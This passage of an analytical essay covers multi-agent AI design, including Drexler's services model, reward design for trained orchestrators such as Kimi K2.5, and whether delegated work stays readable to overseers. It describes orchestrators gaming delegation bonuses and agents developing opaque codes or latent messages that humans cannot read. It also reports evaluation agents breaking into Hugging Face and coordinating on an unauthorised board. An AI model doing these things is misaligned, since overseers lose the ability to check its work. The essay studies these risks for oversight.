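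Separating development from use is meant to keep systems stable. Drexler observes that we use "intelligence" for both the ability to learn and the ability to perform. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, we would still call the scientist intelligent. An AI system can likewise be a fixed release that performs without learning, so developers can test the exact system that clients will use. In the drug review, the model that reads the papers would have fixed weights, carry nothing over from one review to the next, and not help train its successor. An agent that keeps a notes file between jobs already weakens the premise that the tested system is the one clients use. Even if its weights stay fixed, its behaviour next month depends on notes that no tester has seen.

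### Why the parts might not collude

Drexler argues that we could use several highly capable systems to check each other even if we trust none of them, because collusion is fragile. This is his reply to the common objection that the systems would simply cooperate to deceive us, and he traces it to a conversation with Minsky in about 1990. He argues that collusion becomes harder when there are many participants with different histories and goals, when each makes a single decision that the others can't observe, when a few of them can't succeed without the rest, when one defector can expose the scheme, and when nobody knows much about the wider situation.

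Drexler's best point is that good engineering already favours the difficult conditions. Anyone who wants high-quality answers would ask several different systems for proposals and several different critics to find faults. They would use fixed copies without memory and give each copy only the information its task requires. Limiting information in this way works even if the systems communicate in a code nobody can read, since a system can't pass on information it never had.

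Using copies of one model would undo much of this. Extra critics don't help if they are copies that all react to a false verdict in the same way, just as a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the voters share.

So the review would need readers and critics based on different models, and the critics would have to be rewarded in training for finding the readers' mistakes. The critics would also need to see the original papers, because they can't tell what a summary leaves out from the summary alone. Current orchestrators often use subagents that run the same model as the orchestrator or an earlier version of it. Drexler's argument therefore gives us little reason to think they won't collude, although sharing a model doesn't show that they will. We need evidence about shared failures to find out.

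A service with a narrow job could also manipulate its own client. Drexler suggests removing the incentive by judging advice on what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose a health authority is deciding whether to fund the drug, and funding it would save 100 lives. An honest report gives a 60% chance of funding, and an exaggerated one gives 90%. If the developer scores the adviser on lives actually saved, the honest report scores 60 on average and the exaggerated one scores 90. If the developer instead scores it on the lives that would be saved if the authority followed the advice, both reports score 100, so exaggerating gains nothing. Even so, Drexler expects that competition for customers could favour advisers who tell people what they like to hear.

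Finally, he rejects the assumption that many capable systems working together amount to one big agent. A client who deals with several services can consult one of them or its competitor, which nobody can do with a single agent. I find this convincing as a point about what is possible, but we can't infer from it how any particular system will behave.

Drexler himself warns that closely linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

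### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems which only advise people will lose out to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person to approve every action is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can also learn which part of an image to look at, which calculation to run next and which data to collect. So a developer who wants the most capable tool will end up training an agent.

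Drexler's report answers both parts. He agrees that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. But strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also acknowledges that researchers had used reinforcement learning to direct attention, manage memory and design networks, but the results were better components rather than agents with goals in the world.

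Gwern and Drexler are partly talking about different kinds of freedom. Gwern's argument shows that systems do better with more choice over means. A reader that can decide which sections to open, or search for a missing appendix, will probably do better than one that follows fixed steps, and its job can still be bounded. Drexler's safety claim depends mainly on limiting a system's ends, although those limits become harder to enforce as the system gets more ways to pursue its ends.

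Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" is weaker when the client wants something open-ended. A reader of his later work objected that an agent told to make as much money as possible would be enormously valuable to its owner, whatever it did to everyone else. Drexler had already described a similar case, in which a system with internet access and a reward for profit might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to make them fall. He said that money-maximisers present "particularly difficult problems", and he offers no solution beyond better safeguards and defences.

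The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called its ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He broadly accepted that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system was superhuman at everything. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent, and that CAIS might describe the early stage of AI development well but not the truly dangerous stage.

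Drexler can reply that the early stage shapes the later one, because people will by then have strong defensive services and years of experience with strange but survivable failures. That depends on people building the defences in time and being able to see the convergence as it happens. If each merger of two services saves a little money and causes no trouble, there may be no obvious point at which to stop.

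Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, defended CAIS as an outside view, meaning a forecast from the general pattern of progress. AI has been taking on more and more complex tasks in particular domains, so we should expect that to continue. A reader asked him how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train on, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about the technology. A general reasoner might manage it, but it could then also replace many of the narrow services. Shah admitted that he couldn't really explain how to build such a service. He also thought CAIS was probably no more likely than all the alternative paths to advanced AI put together, and that the notion of a "service" was not very precise.

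The reader's question is still a good one, since general language models did replace many narrow systems. But a general reasoner that answers one question and stops is still a service, so this counts against the forecast that AI would be built from specialised parts more than against the safety claim.

Wei Dai worried instead about how developers would respond to Drexler's suggestion that the hard questions will be more about what people choose to do with AI than about what AI systems choose to do. Dai feared that developers would take this as permission to think that they were only building a service and that someone else was responsible for the consequences.

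### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler writes that his abstract model fits reality quite well, even though the technology turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

He had expected each specialised service to have its own specialised system, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that a general model can still fill focused roles, because developers can adapt it to a task through further training or just a prompt. On this view, AI can still be organised as services, but there is much less reason to hope that the systems behind them will be narrow.

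He made larger concessions about agents. In 2019, he had argued that an AGI agent would be harder to build than a set of services, since someone would have to pack every skill into one system. Language models showed how that could happen, and he accepted that this weakened his argument significantly but not decisively. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He also found that language models complicate the premise about small goals. They can be intelligent without having goals of their own, but the right prompt can make them play a system that plans world conquest, and a model that plays this role well enough is actually planning it.

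He thought two other changes favoured safety. First, language models learn about the world mostly from text, so developers had less need to train agents through open-ended trial and error, which he considered more hazardous than training focused on particular tasks. This is less reassuring now that developers have returned to large-scale reinforcement learning, including to train models to delegate. Second, he noted that developers can make copies of a model differ through training and prompts, and can choose whether to let the copies communicate or remember. But copies that differ only in their prompts still have the same weights and history, so they are much less diverse than his argument about collusion required.

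By 2023, Drexler was describing his preferred design as an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and other systems carry it out in limited steps. The 2019 picture was fairly flat, with each request going to whichever service suited it. An open agency has more stable roles and patterns of delegation, which he thought was closer to how people were using language models. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable agency.

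This makes safety depend on how people organise the parts rather than on the parts themselves. A general model can fill any of the roles, so the roles need to stay separate. A trained orchestrator fits this design awkwardly because a single policy both proposes the plan and judges the results. Drexler wanted different systems and people to do those two jobs.

### Where CAIS and factored cognition differ

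Both proposals divide work into parts, but they divide different things for different reasons.

| | Factored cognition | CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| What gets divided | A piece of reasoning | An economy of tasks |
| Purpose of dividing it | Someone can check each step | No part needs a broad goal |
| What a part may know | Little beyond its own question | Whatever helps with the task |
| How a part may work | Through steps that a person could judge | By any method, including an opaque one |
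| What would defeat the purpose | Steps that nobody can judge | Tasks without an end, or services that together act like one agent |

A system can satisfy one proposal without satisfying the other. Suppose a developer trains a single opaque model to read 40 trials and return a verdict, and the training scores only the verdict. The model has a fixed budget, keeps no memory and stops when it has answered. It is a good service in Drexler's sense, but it gives people no way to check its reasoning. Now suppose people write a recipe for repeatedly working out what else would increase sales of the drug, and every step is short and easy to judge. The reasoning is well factored, but the task never ends, and the system as a whole pursues the kind of broad goal that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

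The two proposals therefore disagree about learned decomposition. For Ought, training an orchestrator on final results gives up the main advantage of dividing the work. Drexler saw end-to-end reinforcement learning as a normal way to build services, and expected developers to use it for "managerial" systems as well as for those that do the basic work. He could accept an orchestrator whose method nobody understands, as long as its assignment is limited and its training penalized waste and side effects. He would have much more reason to worry about one with a standing instruction to raise the drug maker's profits, even if each of its subagents read only a single paper.

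## How a model is trained to split and delegate work

Whether a trained orchestrator would satisfy Drexler or Ought depends largely on what its training rewards and which models' weights the reward changes. Moonshot has published both details for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026.

### How Kimi K2.5 learns to delegate

Suppose that one of the training tasks is the review of 40 drug trials. A single attempt goes like this:

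1. The orchestrator receives the task, along with tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that gives a subagent an assignment.
2. The subagents work at the same time, each in its own context. Each one returns a single message when it finishes.
3. The orchestrator reads the messages. It can then start more subagents, use its own tools or give a verdict.
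4. A program scores the attempt.
5. Training adjusts the orchestrator's weights.

The model makes several attempts at each task, and the last step of training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of four attempts are right. The average is 0.5, so training makes the text the orchestrator wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, and the text from the two failed attempts less likely. That text includes the subagents' roles and assignments, so the orchestrator might learn to write "find the description of the placebo in these five papers" rather than "look at these papers".

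Kimi Team treats the text that the subagents write as an observation, like a page of search results, and doesn't train the model to produce it. The orchestrator can learn to ask again when a report is vague, but the subagents, which are frozen earlier versions of the same model, don't learn to write better reports. To save computing power, Kimi Team began with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

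The choice of tasks also matters. Kimi Team wrote training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. Delegation is more likely to succeed on these tasks, although their instructions don't include telling the orchestrator to delegate.

### Why the reward has three parts

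Kimi Team calculates the reward for an attempt as follows:

λ1·r_parallel + λ2·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel is a bonus for starting subagents, and r_finish is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ1 and λ2 set the size of the two bonuses.

The bonuses are there because rewarding only the result can fail early in training. An orchestrator that has never delegated will probably do it badly and get worse results than it would alone, so training discourages delegation before the orchestrator can improve at it. Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. A bonus for starting subagents helps prevent it, but the orchestrator can earn that bonus by starting many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and added r_finish to discourage it.

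The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A right verdict is worth 1, and each bonus is worth up to 0.3.

| What the orchestrator does | Average reward for the result only | With the bonus for starting subagents | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Delegates clumsily; subagents finish 80% of subtasks | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Starts subagents that finish nothing, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
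| Gives subagents trivial subtasks, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

If the reward counts only the result, working alone scores higher than clumsy delegation. The first bonus, for starting subagents, reverses that order, but starting useless subagents scores higher still. The second bonus, for subagents that finish their tasks, puts real delegation ahead of starting subagents that finish nothing. The model can still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial tasks, because a subagent that only has to report the title of each paper will finish every time.

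Keeping the bonuses would be a mistake, so Kimi Team gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, which leaves the result of the task as the goal. An orchestrator that has learned to delegate well will still delegate where that improves results, but handing out trivial subtasks is no longer rewarded.

### Critical steps

Kimi Team also limits how long an attempt can take, so speed still matters after the bonuses are gone. It measures length in critical steps. When several people work on a project at once, the project takes as long as its slowest branch, and Kimi Team applies the same idea to subagents. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator usually takes one step, and if that step starts a group of subagents, the stage lasts until the slowest one finishes:

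CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main + max_i S_sub,i)

The sum runs over the stages t. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and S_sub,i is the number subagent i takes.

Suppose each of the 40 trials takes ten steps to read, and the orchestrator needs one step to start a group of subagents and one to give the verdict. Working alone, it needs about 401 critical steps. With eight subagents that read five trials each, it needs 1 + 50 + 1 = 52. But if one subagent gets 19 trials and the other seven get three each, the verdict has to wait for the subagent with 19, and the orchestrator needs 1 + 190 + 1 = 192.

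| How the orchestrator divides 40 trials | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| It reads all of them itself | 401 | 401 |
| Eight subagents, five trials each | 52 | 402 |
| Eight subagents, one with 19 trials and seven with three | 192 | 402 |
| Forty subagents, one trial each | 12 | 402 |
| Sixteen subagents, five trials each, so that two read every trial | 52 | 802 |

This limit encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly among subagents, but it restricts waiting time rather than total work. Drexler wanted services with bounded resources, which this limit only partly achieves, since a hundred extra subagents add nothing to the count as long as none of them is the slowest. This has an upside for safety, because the orchestrator can have a second subagent check every trial without raising the count, but the limit doesn't encourage such checks. The count also doesn't depend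 on how the orchestrator groups the trials. Splitting them by dose, which a reviewer could easily follow, takes 52 critical steps, and so does splitting them at random.

The two versions with eight subagents also show why starting many subagents doesn't guarantee that work is divided well. *SwarmBench* measures this with "parallelism gain", the time the work would take if done one piece at a time, divided by the time it actually takes. If every step takes equally long, the gain is about 7.7 for the even split and 2.1 for the uneven one. *SwarmBench* found that K2.5 had the highest rate of parallel execution of the models tested, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate.

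### What the training achieved

During training, K2.5's success rate and the amount of work it ran in parallel both increased. The increase in parallel work is hard to interpret because the reward included a bonus for starting subagents for part of training. Test results are more informative, and the table shows percentages from Moonshot's own evaluations, including those of two later models.

| Model and test | One agent | One agent with context management | Orchestrator with subagents |
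|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| K2.5, Moonshot's own test of delegation | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |
| K2.6, BrowseComp | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| K2.6, WideSearch | – | 80.8 | – |
| K3, BrowseComp | 90.4 | 91.2 | – |

BrowseComp consists of research questions that take many searches to answer, and K2.5 gained almost 18 points on it by delegating. But the baseline is weak, because Kimi Team counted a task as failed if it overflowed the single agent's context window. The single agent reached 74.9% with a crude form of context management that discards the history whenever it gets too long. So it gained about 14 of the 18 points without delegating.

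K2.5 gained about six points on WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts from many sources. It gained almost 17 points on Moonshot's own test, which is less surprising because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward working in parallel.

The improvement in speed is clearer. According to Kimi Team, K2.5 needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps to reach a given score on wide searches when it didn't delegate, and the difference was largest at the highest target scores.

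These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from training. They compare K2.5 with subagents to K2.5 without them, and an orchestrator not trained to delegate might have made some of the same gains with the same tools. The subagents also provide a lot of extra computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each subagent could take 100.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, from April 2026, compares the next model with and without subagents. This comparison is fairer because the single agent also had context management. Delegation added about three points on BrowseComp. K2.6 working alone did better than K2.5 with subagents on both BrowseComp and WideSearch.

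Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, doesn't include a separate score for delegation. K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp just by keeping everything in its million-token context window. This weakens one reason to delegate, that a single agent runs out of space, but it doesn't show that delegation has become useless, because K3 is also a much larger model. Moonshot still offers delegation. Its *Agent Swarm* lists a "K3 Swarm" model and names parallel-agent reinforcement learning, the method introduced with K2.5, as the way it trains the swarm.

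### A small model that plans for larger ones

K2.5's orchestrator can search and read as well as delegate. The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a model, the Conductor, that only plans (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). It has 7 billion weights, compared with about a trillion for K2.5. The models it directs, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from several companies and are mostly much larger than the Conductor.

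For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists, which give the model that does each step, its subtask in plain language, and the earlier answers it can see. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one model to work out an efficient method and a second model, which could see that method, to turn it into Python code. Ordinary code runs the steps in order, and the last step's output becomes the answer.

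For the drug review, the Conductor might assign three models to assess the evidence independently, a fourth to check for disagreements and a fifth to produce the verdict. People could read this plan before any of the models ran. In that respect, the Conductor is closer to Ought's recipes than K2.5 is, because K2.5's orchestrator chooses each step as results come in. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can assign a step to itself, which lets it write a new plan based on the work done so far.

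The reward is 0 if the program can't extract the three lists from the Conductor's text, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The 0.5 for correct formatting stops mattering once the Conductor has learned the format, because training compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far apart the rewards are.

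Suppose four plans all have the right format and one leads to the right answer. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. After the adjustment, the successful plan gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same values. Both methods end up rewarding the result, but Kimi Team has to phase out its bonuses deliberately, while the effect of the Conductor's format reward fades by itself.

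Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems. It learned to bring in models as planners, to ask for checks and revisions, and to combine independent attempts in a final debate. The training didn't directly reward any of these strategies, although the prompt included examples of the output format. The Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the individual models.

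### Training the subagents too

Training K2.5 and the Conductor doesn't change the models that do the subtasks. Joint training updates those models along with the orchestrator, so they can get better at the particular subtasks it gives them. MATPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, trains a single model in both roles, so the same weights assign the subtasks and carry them out.

The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to the result. Only the final verdict is scored, and the simplest rule is to give every agent that score. Suppose the verdict is right only if all eight subagents do their jobs correctly, and each does so 90% of the time. The team then succeeds 43% of the time (0.9^8). When it fails, only 1.4 subagents on average have made a mistake, but training discourages what all eight did. Over many attempts, the unfair penalties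 average out, because a mistake always leads to failure and good work sometimes leads to success. But learning this way is slow and noisy, and the problem gets worse as the team grows.

The opposite problem arises when the team reaches the right verdict despite a subagent's mistakes. In the earlier example of a majority verdict with 27 favourable trials out of 40, a subagent could misread all five of its trials, and at least 22 favourable ones would remain. The verdict would still be right, so training would reinforce the misreading. Such training improves the team's verdict but can leave individual subagents unreliable, which matters to anyone who hopes that reliable parts will make the system safe.

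It's also hard to judge the orchestrator's decisions. If it starts eight subagents and gets the right answer, the trace doesn't show whether four would have been enough, because it never tried four. Zhang treats this as a basic difficulty in learning when to start subagents. Freezing the subagents doesn't solve it, because in K2.5's training a successful attempt still reinforces everything the orchestrator wrote, including its instructions to a subagent that contributed nothing.

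One remedy is for the developer to remove one subagent's report, have the orchestrator combine the other seven, and see whether the verdict changes. Doing this for all eight subagents takes eight extra runs of the last step. But in the example with 27 favourable trials, the verdict stays the same whichever report the developer removes, so every subagent would get zero credit for a correct verdict.

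Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this. A subagent's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it joins the team, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The values always add up to what the whole team achieved, so the credit doesn't vanish when subagents can cover for each other. But the calculation grows quickly with team size. Eight subagents can form 256 different teams, including the empty one, and each additional subagent doubles the number, so the values for large teams have to be estimated. Zhang's survey includes one method that gives agents credit based on Shapley values and another that estimates how much individual messages changed the outcome.

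Joint training also makes the orchestrator's learning less stable. The orchestrator may learn that a certain instruction gets a careful report, but after the next update the subagents may respond to the same instruction differently. The subagents face a similar problem, because the assignments they receive keep changing. Freezing the subagents keeps their behavior stable while the orchestrator learns, but it also prevents them from getting better at their work.

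### Which decisions get trained

Of Zhang's five decisions, only the choice of when to start a subagent has its own bonus in K2.5's reward, and only for part of training. The orchestrator learns from the overall reward how to define roles, word assignments and combine reports. The Conductor learns to choose the models, write their subtasks and decide what each model sees, but whichever model has the last step gives the final answer.

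K2.5 fits Zhang's finding that no method in the pool explicitly trains the decision to stop. The result and the limit on critical steps both influence when its orchestrator stops, but no part of the reward is specifically for stopping at the right time. This gap matters for Drexler's argument about bounded services.

An orchestrator can also learn these decisions without any reward. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can only delegate or finish. When it delegates, it chooses the subagent's instructions, context, tools and underlying model. Ruan and colleagues trained it to imitate records of expert delegation, including when the expert finished. This raised its success rate on GAIA, a test of real-world tasks for AI assistants, by 11.5%. In another version, they left the weights unchanged and had a separate model rewrite the orchestrator's prompt based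 on its results and costs. This raised success on GAIA by 3% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

Zhang also recorded what each method gives credit to. Of the 84 works in the pool, 36 have no entry for this, since the pool also includes benchmarks, safety papers and other background. The other 48 divide as follows:

| What receives the credit or training signal | Works in Zhang's pool |
|---|---|
| A whole agent | 23 |
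| A role, such as planner or worker | 10 |
| The orchestrator | 8 |
| A single turn | 5 |
| A single message | 2 |

Only one of the two works in the last row explicitly estimates what difference a message made. Zhang chose the pool by hand and warns against treating the counts as estimates for the whole field. Within this pool, though, researchers have done far more to reward agents for overall performance than to find out which messages helped.

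### What "end-to-end" covers

Researchers use "end-to-end" in two senses, which makes these methods easy to confuse. Nielsen and colleagues call the Conductor's training end-to-end because the reward depends on the final answer, even though only the small planning model is trained. Kimi Team uses the term for training the orchestrator and subagents together, which it avoided doing for K2.5. But by the end of training, K2.5's orchestrator is rewarded for the final result, like the Conductor.

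In MuZero's training, the final result determined the reward for every decision. With K2.5 and the Conductor, it determines the reward only for the orchestrator's decisions. It's clearer to ask which weights change and what the training rewards.

| Method | Weights that change | Weights that stay fixed | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator's | The subagents' | At first, starting subagents, finishing subtasks and the result; by the end, only the result, within a limit on critical steps |
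| Conductor | The planning model's | Those of the models it directs | A plan in the right format and a right final answer |
| AORCHESTRA, imitation | The orchestrator's | The subagents' | Nothing; the orchestrator copies expert decisions |
| AORCHESTRA, prompt editing | None | All | Nothing; another model edits the prompt to improve results and reduce cost |
| MATPO | Those of the one model that plays both roles | None | Mainly the final answer |

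Ought's warning about tuning the parts to raise the whole system's score applies most directly to methods like MATPO. Training can't change a frozen subagent in K2.5, but the orchestrator can still learn to use it in ways nobody intended. For instance, it might learn that an oddly worded request produces a more useful report.

### No reward for a division people can follow

None of these rewards depends on whether a person could understand how the orchestrator divided the work. K2.5's bonuses are for starting subagents and completing subtasks, whatever the subtasks are. Elsewhere in K2.5's training, Kimi Team rewards the model for using fewer tokens, and has other models grade its work for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, appearance and following instructions. These grades also apply to search and coding agents, but none of the listed criteria concerns how an agent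 splits up a task. The prompt Kimi Team used for testing tells the orchestrator to give each subagent a "clear, specific system prompt", but the reward doesn't depend on whether the orchestrator does so.

The Conductor's format requirement comes closest. It guarantees a written plan that lists which model does each subtask and which answers it sees. But the program only checks that it can parse the lists, so a subtask such as "do the same as before, but better" would pass.

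Ruan and colleagues define their overall objective as success minus a penalty for cost, so it doesn't reward dividing work clearly. Their imitation training could teach a model to do this, but only if the expert examples were clear. Zhang's survey mentions rewards for splitting a task correctly, but a correct split can still be hard to follow.

In the drug review, one orchestrator might give each subagent five trials and ask the same two questions about every trial. Another might hand out overlapping batches, ask each subagent different questions, and combine the reports in a way that no reviewer could reconstruct. If both reach the right verdict within the step limit, they get the same final reward. If the second is right slightly more often, training will favour it.

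## Whether the record of delegated work stays readable

An orchestrator that writes its assignments in English leaves a record of them even if its training never rewards clarity. But for that record to be as useful as people hoped, four things have to be true:

- The record exists in text.
- The people overseeing the system can get it.
- They can understand it.
- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the result.

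People often call a system transparent when only one or two of these hold. In the review of 40 drug trials, each can be true without the next. The orchestrator might write plain English assignments that the software encrypts before the reviewer sees them. Or the reviewer might have every message and find that a subagent reported on its five trials with "P P x P? P, rest as r2", which makes sense only to an agent that knows what "r2" refers to. Or the report might be clear but misleading in a way that nobody can catch by reading it more carefully. It might read "Trial 7 used a placebo, because the methods section describes matching capsules", when in fact the model recognised a famous trial from its training data and only looked for the capsules afterwards.

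### Encrypted instructions in Codex

Until June 2026, developers who used OpenAI's Codex could open the session history on their own computers and read the task the main agent had given each subagent. On June 5, OpenAI merged a change that encrypts these messages, according to *Regression*, a bug report by ignatremizov (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the history now contains an unreadable string in place of the task.

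OpenAI's servers decrypt each message before passing it to the subagent's model, so OpenAI can read the instructions but the developer can't. The developer can still see when the main agent started a subagent. In the drug review, the orchestrator might tell one subagent "Decide whether trial 17 used a placebo" and another "Find grounds for counting trial 18 as placebo-controlled". A reviewer who could read the second instruction would know to distrust the answer, but can't tell the two instructions apart when they're encrypted.

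According to The Decoder, developers using GPT-5.5 couldn't turn the encryption off for a while, but OpenAI apparently switched that model back to readable messages. Encryption was still mandatory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while messages from the smallest, Luna, stayed readable. Some developers complained that handoffs failed because the system couldn't decrypt the assignment.

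OpenAI had given no reason when The Decoder published its report. Some users suspected that it wanted to stop competitors from training models on the messages. The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI's API, which developers' programs use to access its models, already encrypts intermediate states to avoid storing them in readable form on its servers.

*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) identifies the bug report's author as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. As a compromise, Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep the encrypted delivery but also save a readable copy in the developer's local history. This would be compatible with the privacy explanation, since the copy wouldn't need to be stored on OpenAI's servers, but not with the other explanation, since a competitor can also sign up as a developer. In late July the request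 was still open, though an OpenAI contributor had reportedly declined it because the protocol was still in development.

Encryption has since become a documented feature of the separate multi-agent mode in OpenAI's API. That mode works with all the GPT-5.6 models, so it encrypts messages even for Luna. Developers can see which agents sent and received each message, but OpenAI doesn't offer summaries of the agents' reasoning in this mode. Developers can also see some of what subagents do, because their own program runs any custom tools that the agents call. If the agents open papers with a custom tool, a reviewer could see that a subagent opened trials 11 to 15, but not what the root agent had told it to look for.

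### Do limits on length make messages cryptic?

If agents got into the habit of writing messages that only other agents understand, that would be harder to undo than encryption, because a company can reverse a decision to encrypt, and the text underneath may be clear. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training models as subagents pushes them to communicate efficiently within limits on tokens and turns, which may make their messages harder to interpret. He reasons from incentives and gives no measurements.

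A limit on tokens probably encourages short messages, while a limit on turns probably encourages longer and clearer ones, because the orchestrator has fewer chances to brief a subagent. Kimi K2.5's critical steps are a limit of the second kind. They count steps, not words, so they don't favour "P P x P? P" over a full paragraph. But elsewhere in training, Kimi Team did reward the model for using fewer tokens.

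The closest thing to a test is an experiment with an invented medical emergency. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes an alien that falls ill on Earth. A stranger can see the symptoms but doesn't know the alien's anatomy, and has to consult an expert doctor at a distance. The patient gets worse if they take too long to communicate. In *GlossoGen* (2026), the paper about this experiment, agents developed new, non-English languages only when they had a limited communication budget and a stage for discussing what had happened, and the models were capable enough. The languages had productive grammatical rules, so they were more than lists of abbreviations.

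This supports Anderson's worry, but it also suggests that tight limits aren't enough by themselves to produce a code. K2.5's subagents each return one message when they finish, so they have no discussion afterwards in which to agree on one. Reinforcement learning could take the place of that discussion, since it repeats a task many times and adjusts the model based on the results. Freezing the subagents gives partial protection, because only the orchestrator can adapt. But *GlossoGen* also found that new agents could learn an existing language, sometimes even when they were too weak to invent one. A frozen subagent might therefore be able to follow a code that the orchestrator explains to it, although people could also read that explanation in the trace.

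Agents can also become hard to follow without being pushed to save words. In Emergence World, an experiment by the AI laboratory Emergence, eight small populations of agents lived in simulated societies for days or weeks. Agents invented their own expressions, though nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. In one world, they started calling independent reviewers "cold hands". Another phrase, "the ledger remembers", meant that past actions would count against you, and agents used it more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The researchers had the full transcripts, but much of the conversation around these phrases was impenetrable on a first reading.

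The complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent 20 years studying how groups come to share words, warns against a dramatic reading of these results. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the Emergence agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were compressed, some used metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. The researchers ran each world only once, so we don't know how reliably any of this happens.

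Agents doing practical work have also developed conventions that people could decipher. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Baronchelli describes how terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" came to affect what the agents did. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked out the agents' conventions for sharing files and managing shared resources. Still, a team investigating an attack has much more time than someone overseeing everyday work.

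None of these cases shows how an orchestrator's messages change as it trains under a token limit. A developer could find out with fairly little effort by showing people assignments from early and late in training and asking them what each subagent is supposed to do. Schmidt Sciences suggests a more demanding standard, that a person could take over from one of the agents. In the drug review, testing this would mean giving a human reviewer one subagent's assignment and seeing whether they could do the job.

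### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without producing text. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers for every token and keeps some of them in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. When a subagent finishes reading five trials, its cache contains far more than its report does. Normally the orchestrator receives only the report and processes it from scratch. In latent communication, the subagent sends some of its internal numbers instead.

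*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes three kinds of content that agents can send. Embeddings convey the least, because they are the numbers that represent individual tokens before the model processes them. Hidden states come from partway through the computation and include intermediate reasoning. The full KV cache conveys the most, because it also includes what the receiver needs to look back at earlier tokens.

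A 2026 method called LatentMAS sends the full cache. Before sending it, the agent takes a number of "latent steps", feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The receiving agent has to use the same model. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that it then carries on as if it had generated the sender's internal representations itself. LatentMAS needs no extra training, and on reasoning and coding tests it was 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than agents communicating in text and about four times as fast.

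This would work badly for the 40-trial review. If eight subagents each sent a full cache, the orchestrator would have all 40 papers in its context again, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to delegate. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the receiver send each sender a request for the information it needs. The sender measures how strongly the request makes it attend to each position in the text it has read, and sends only the cache entries for the highest-scoring positions.

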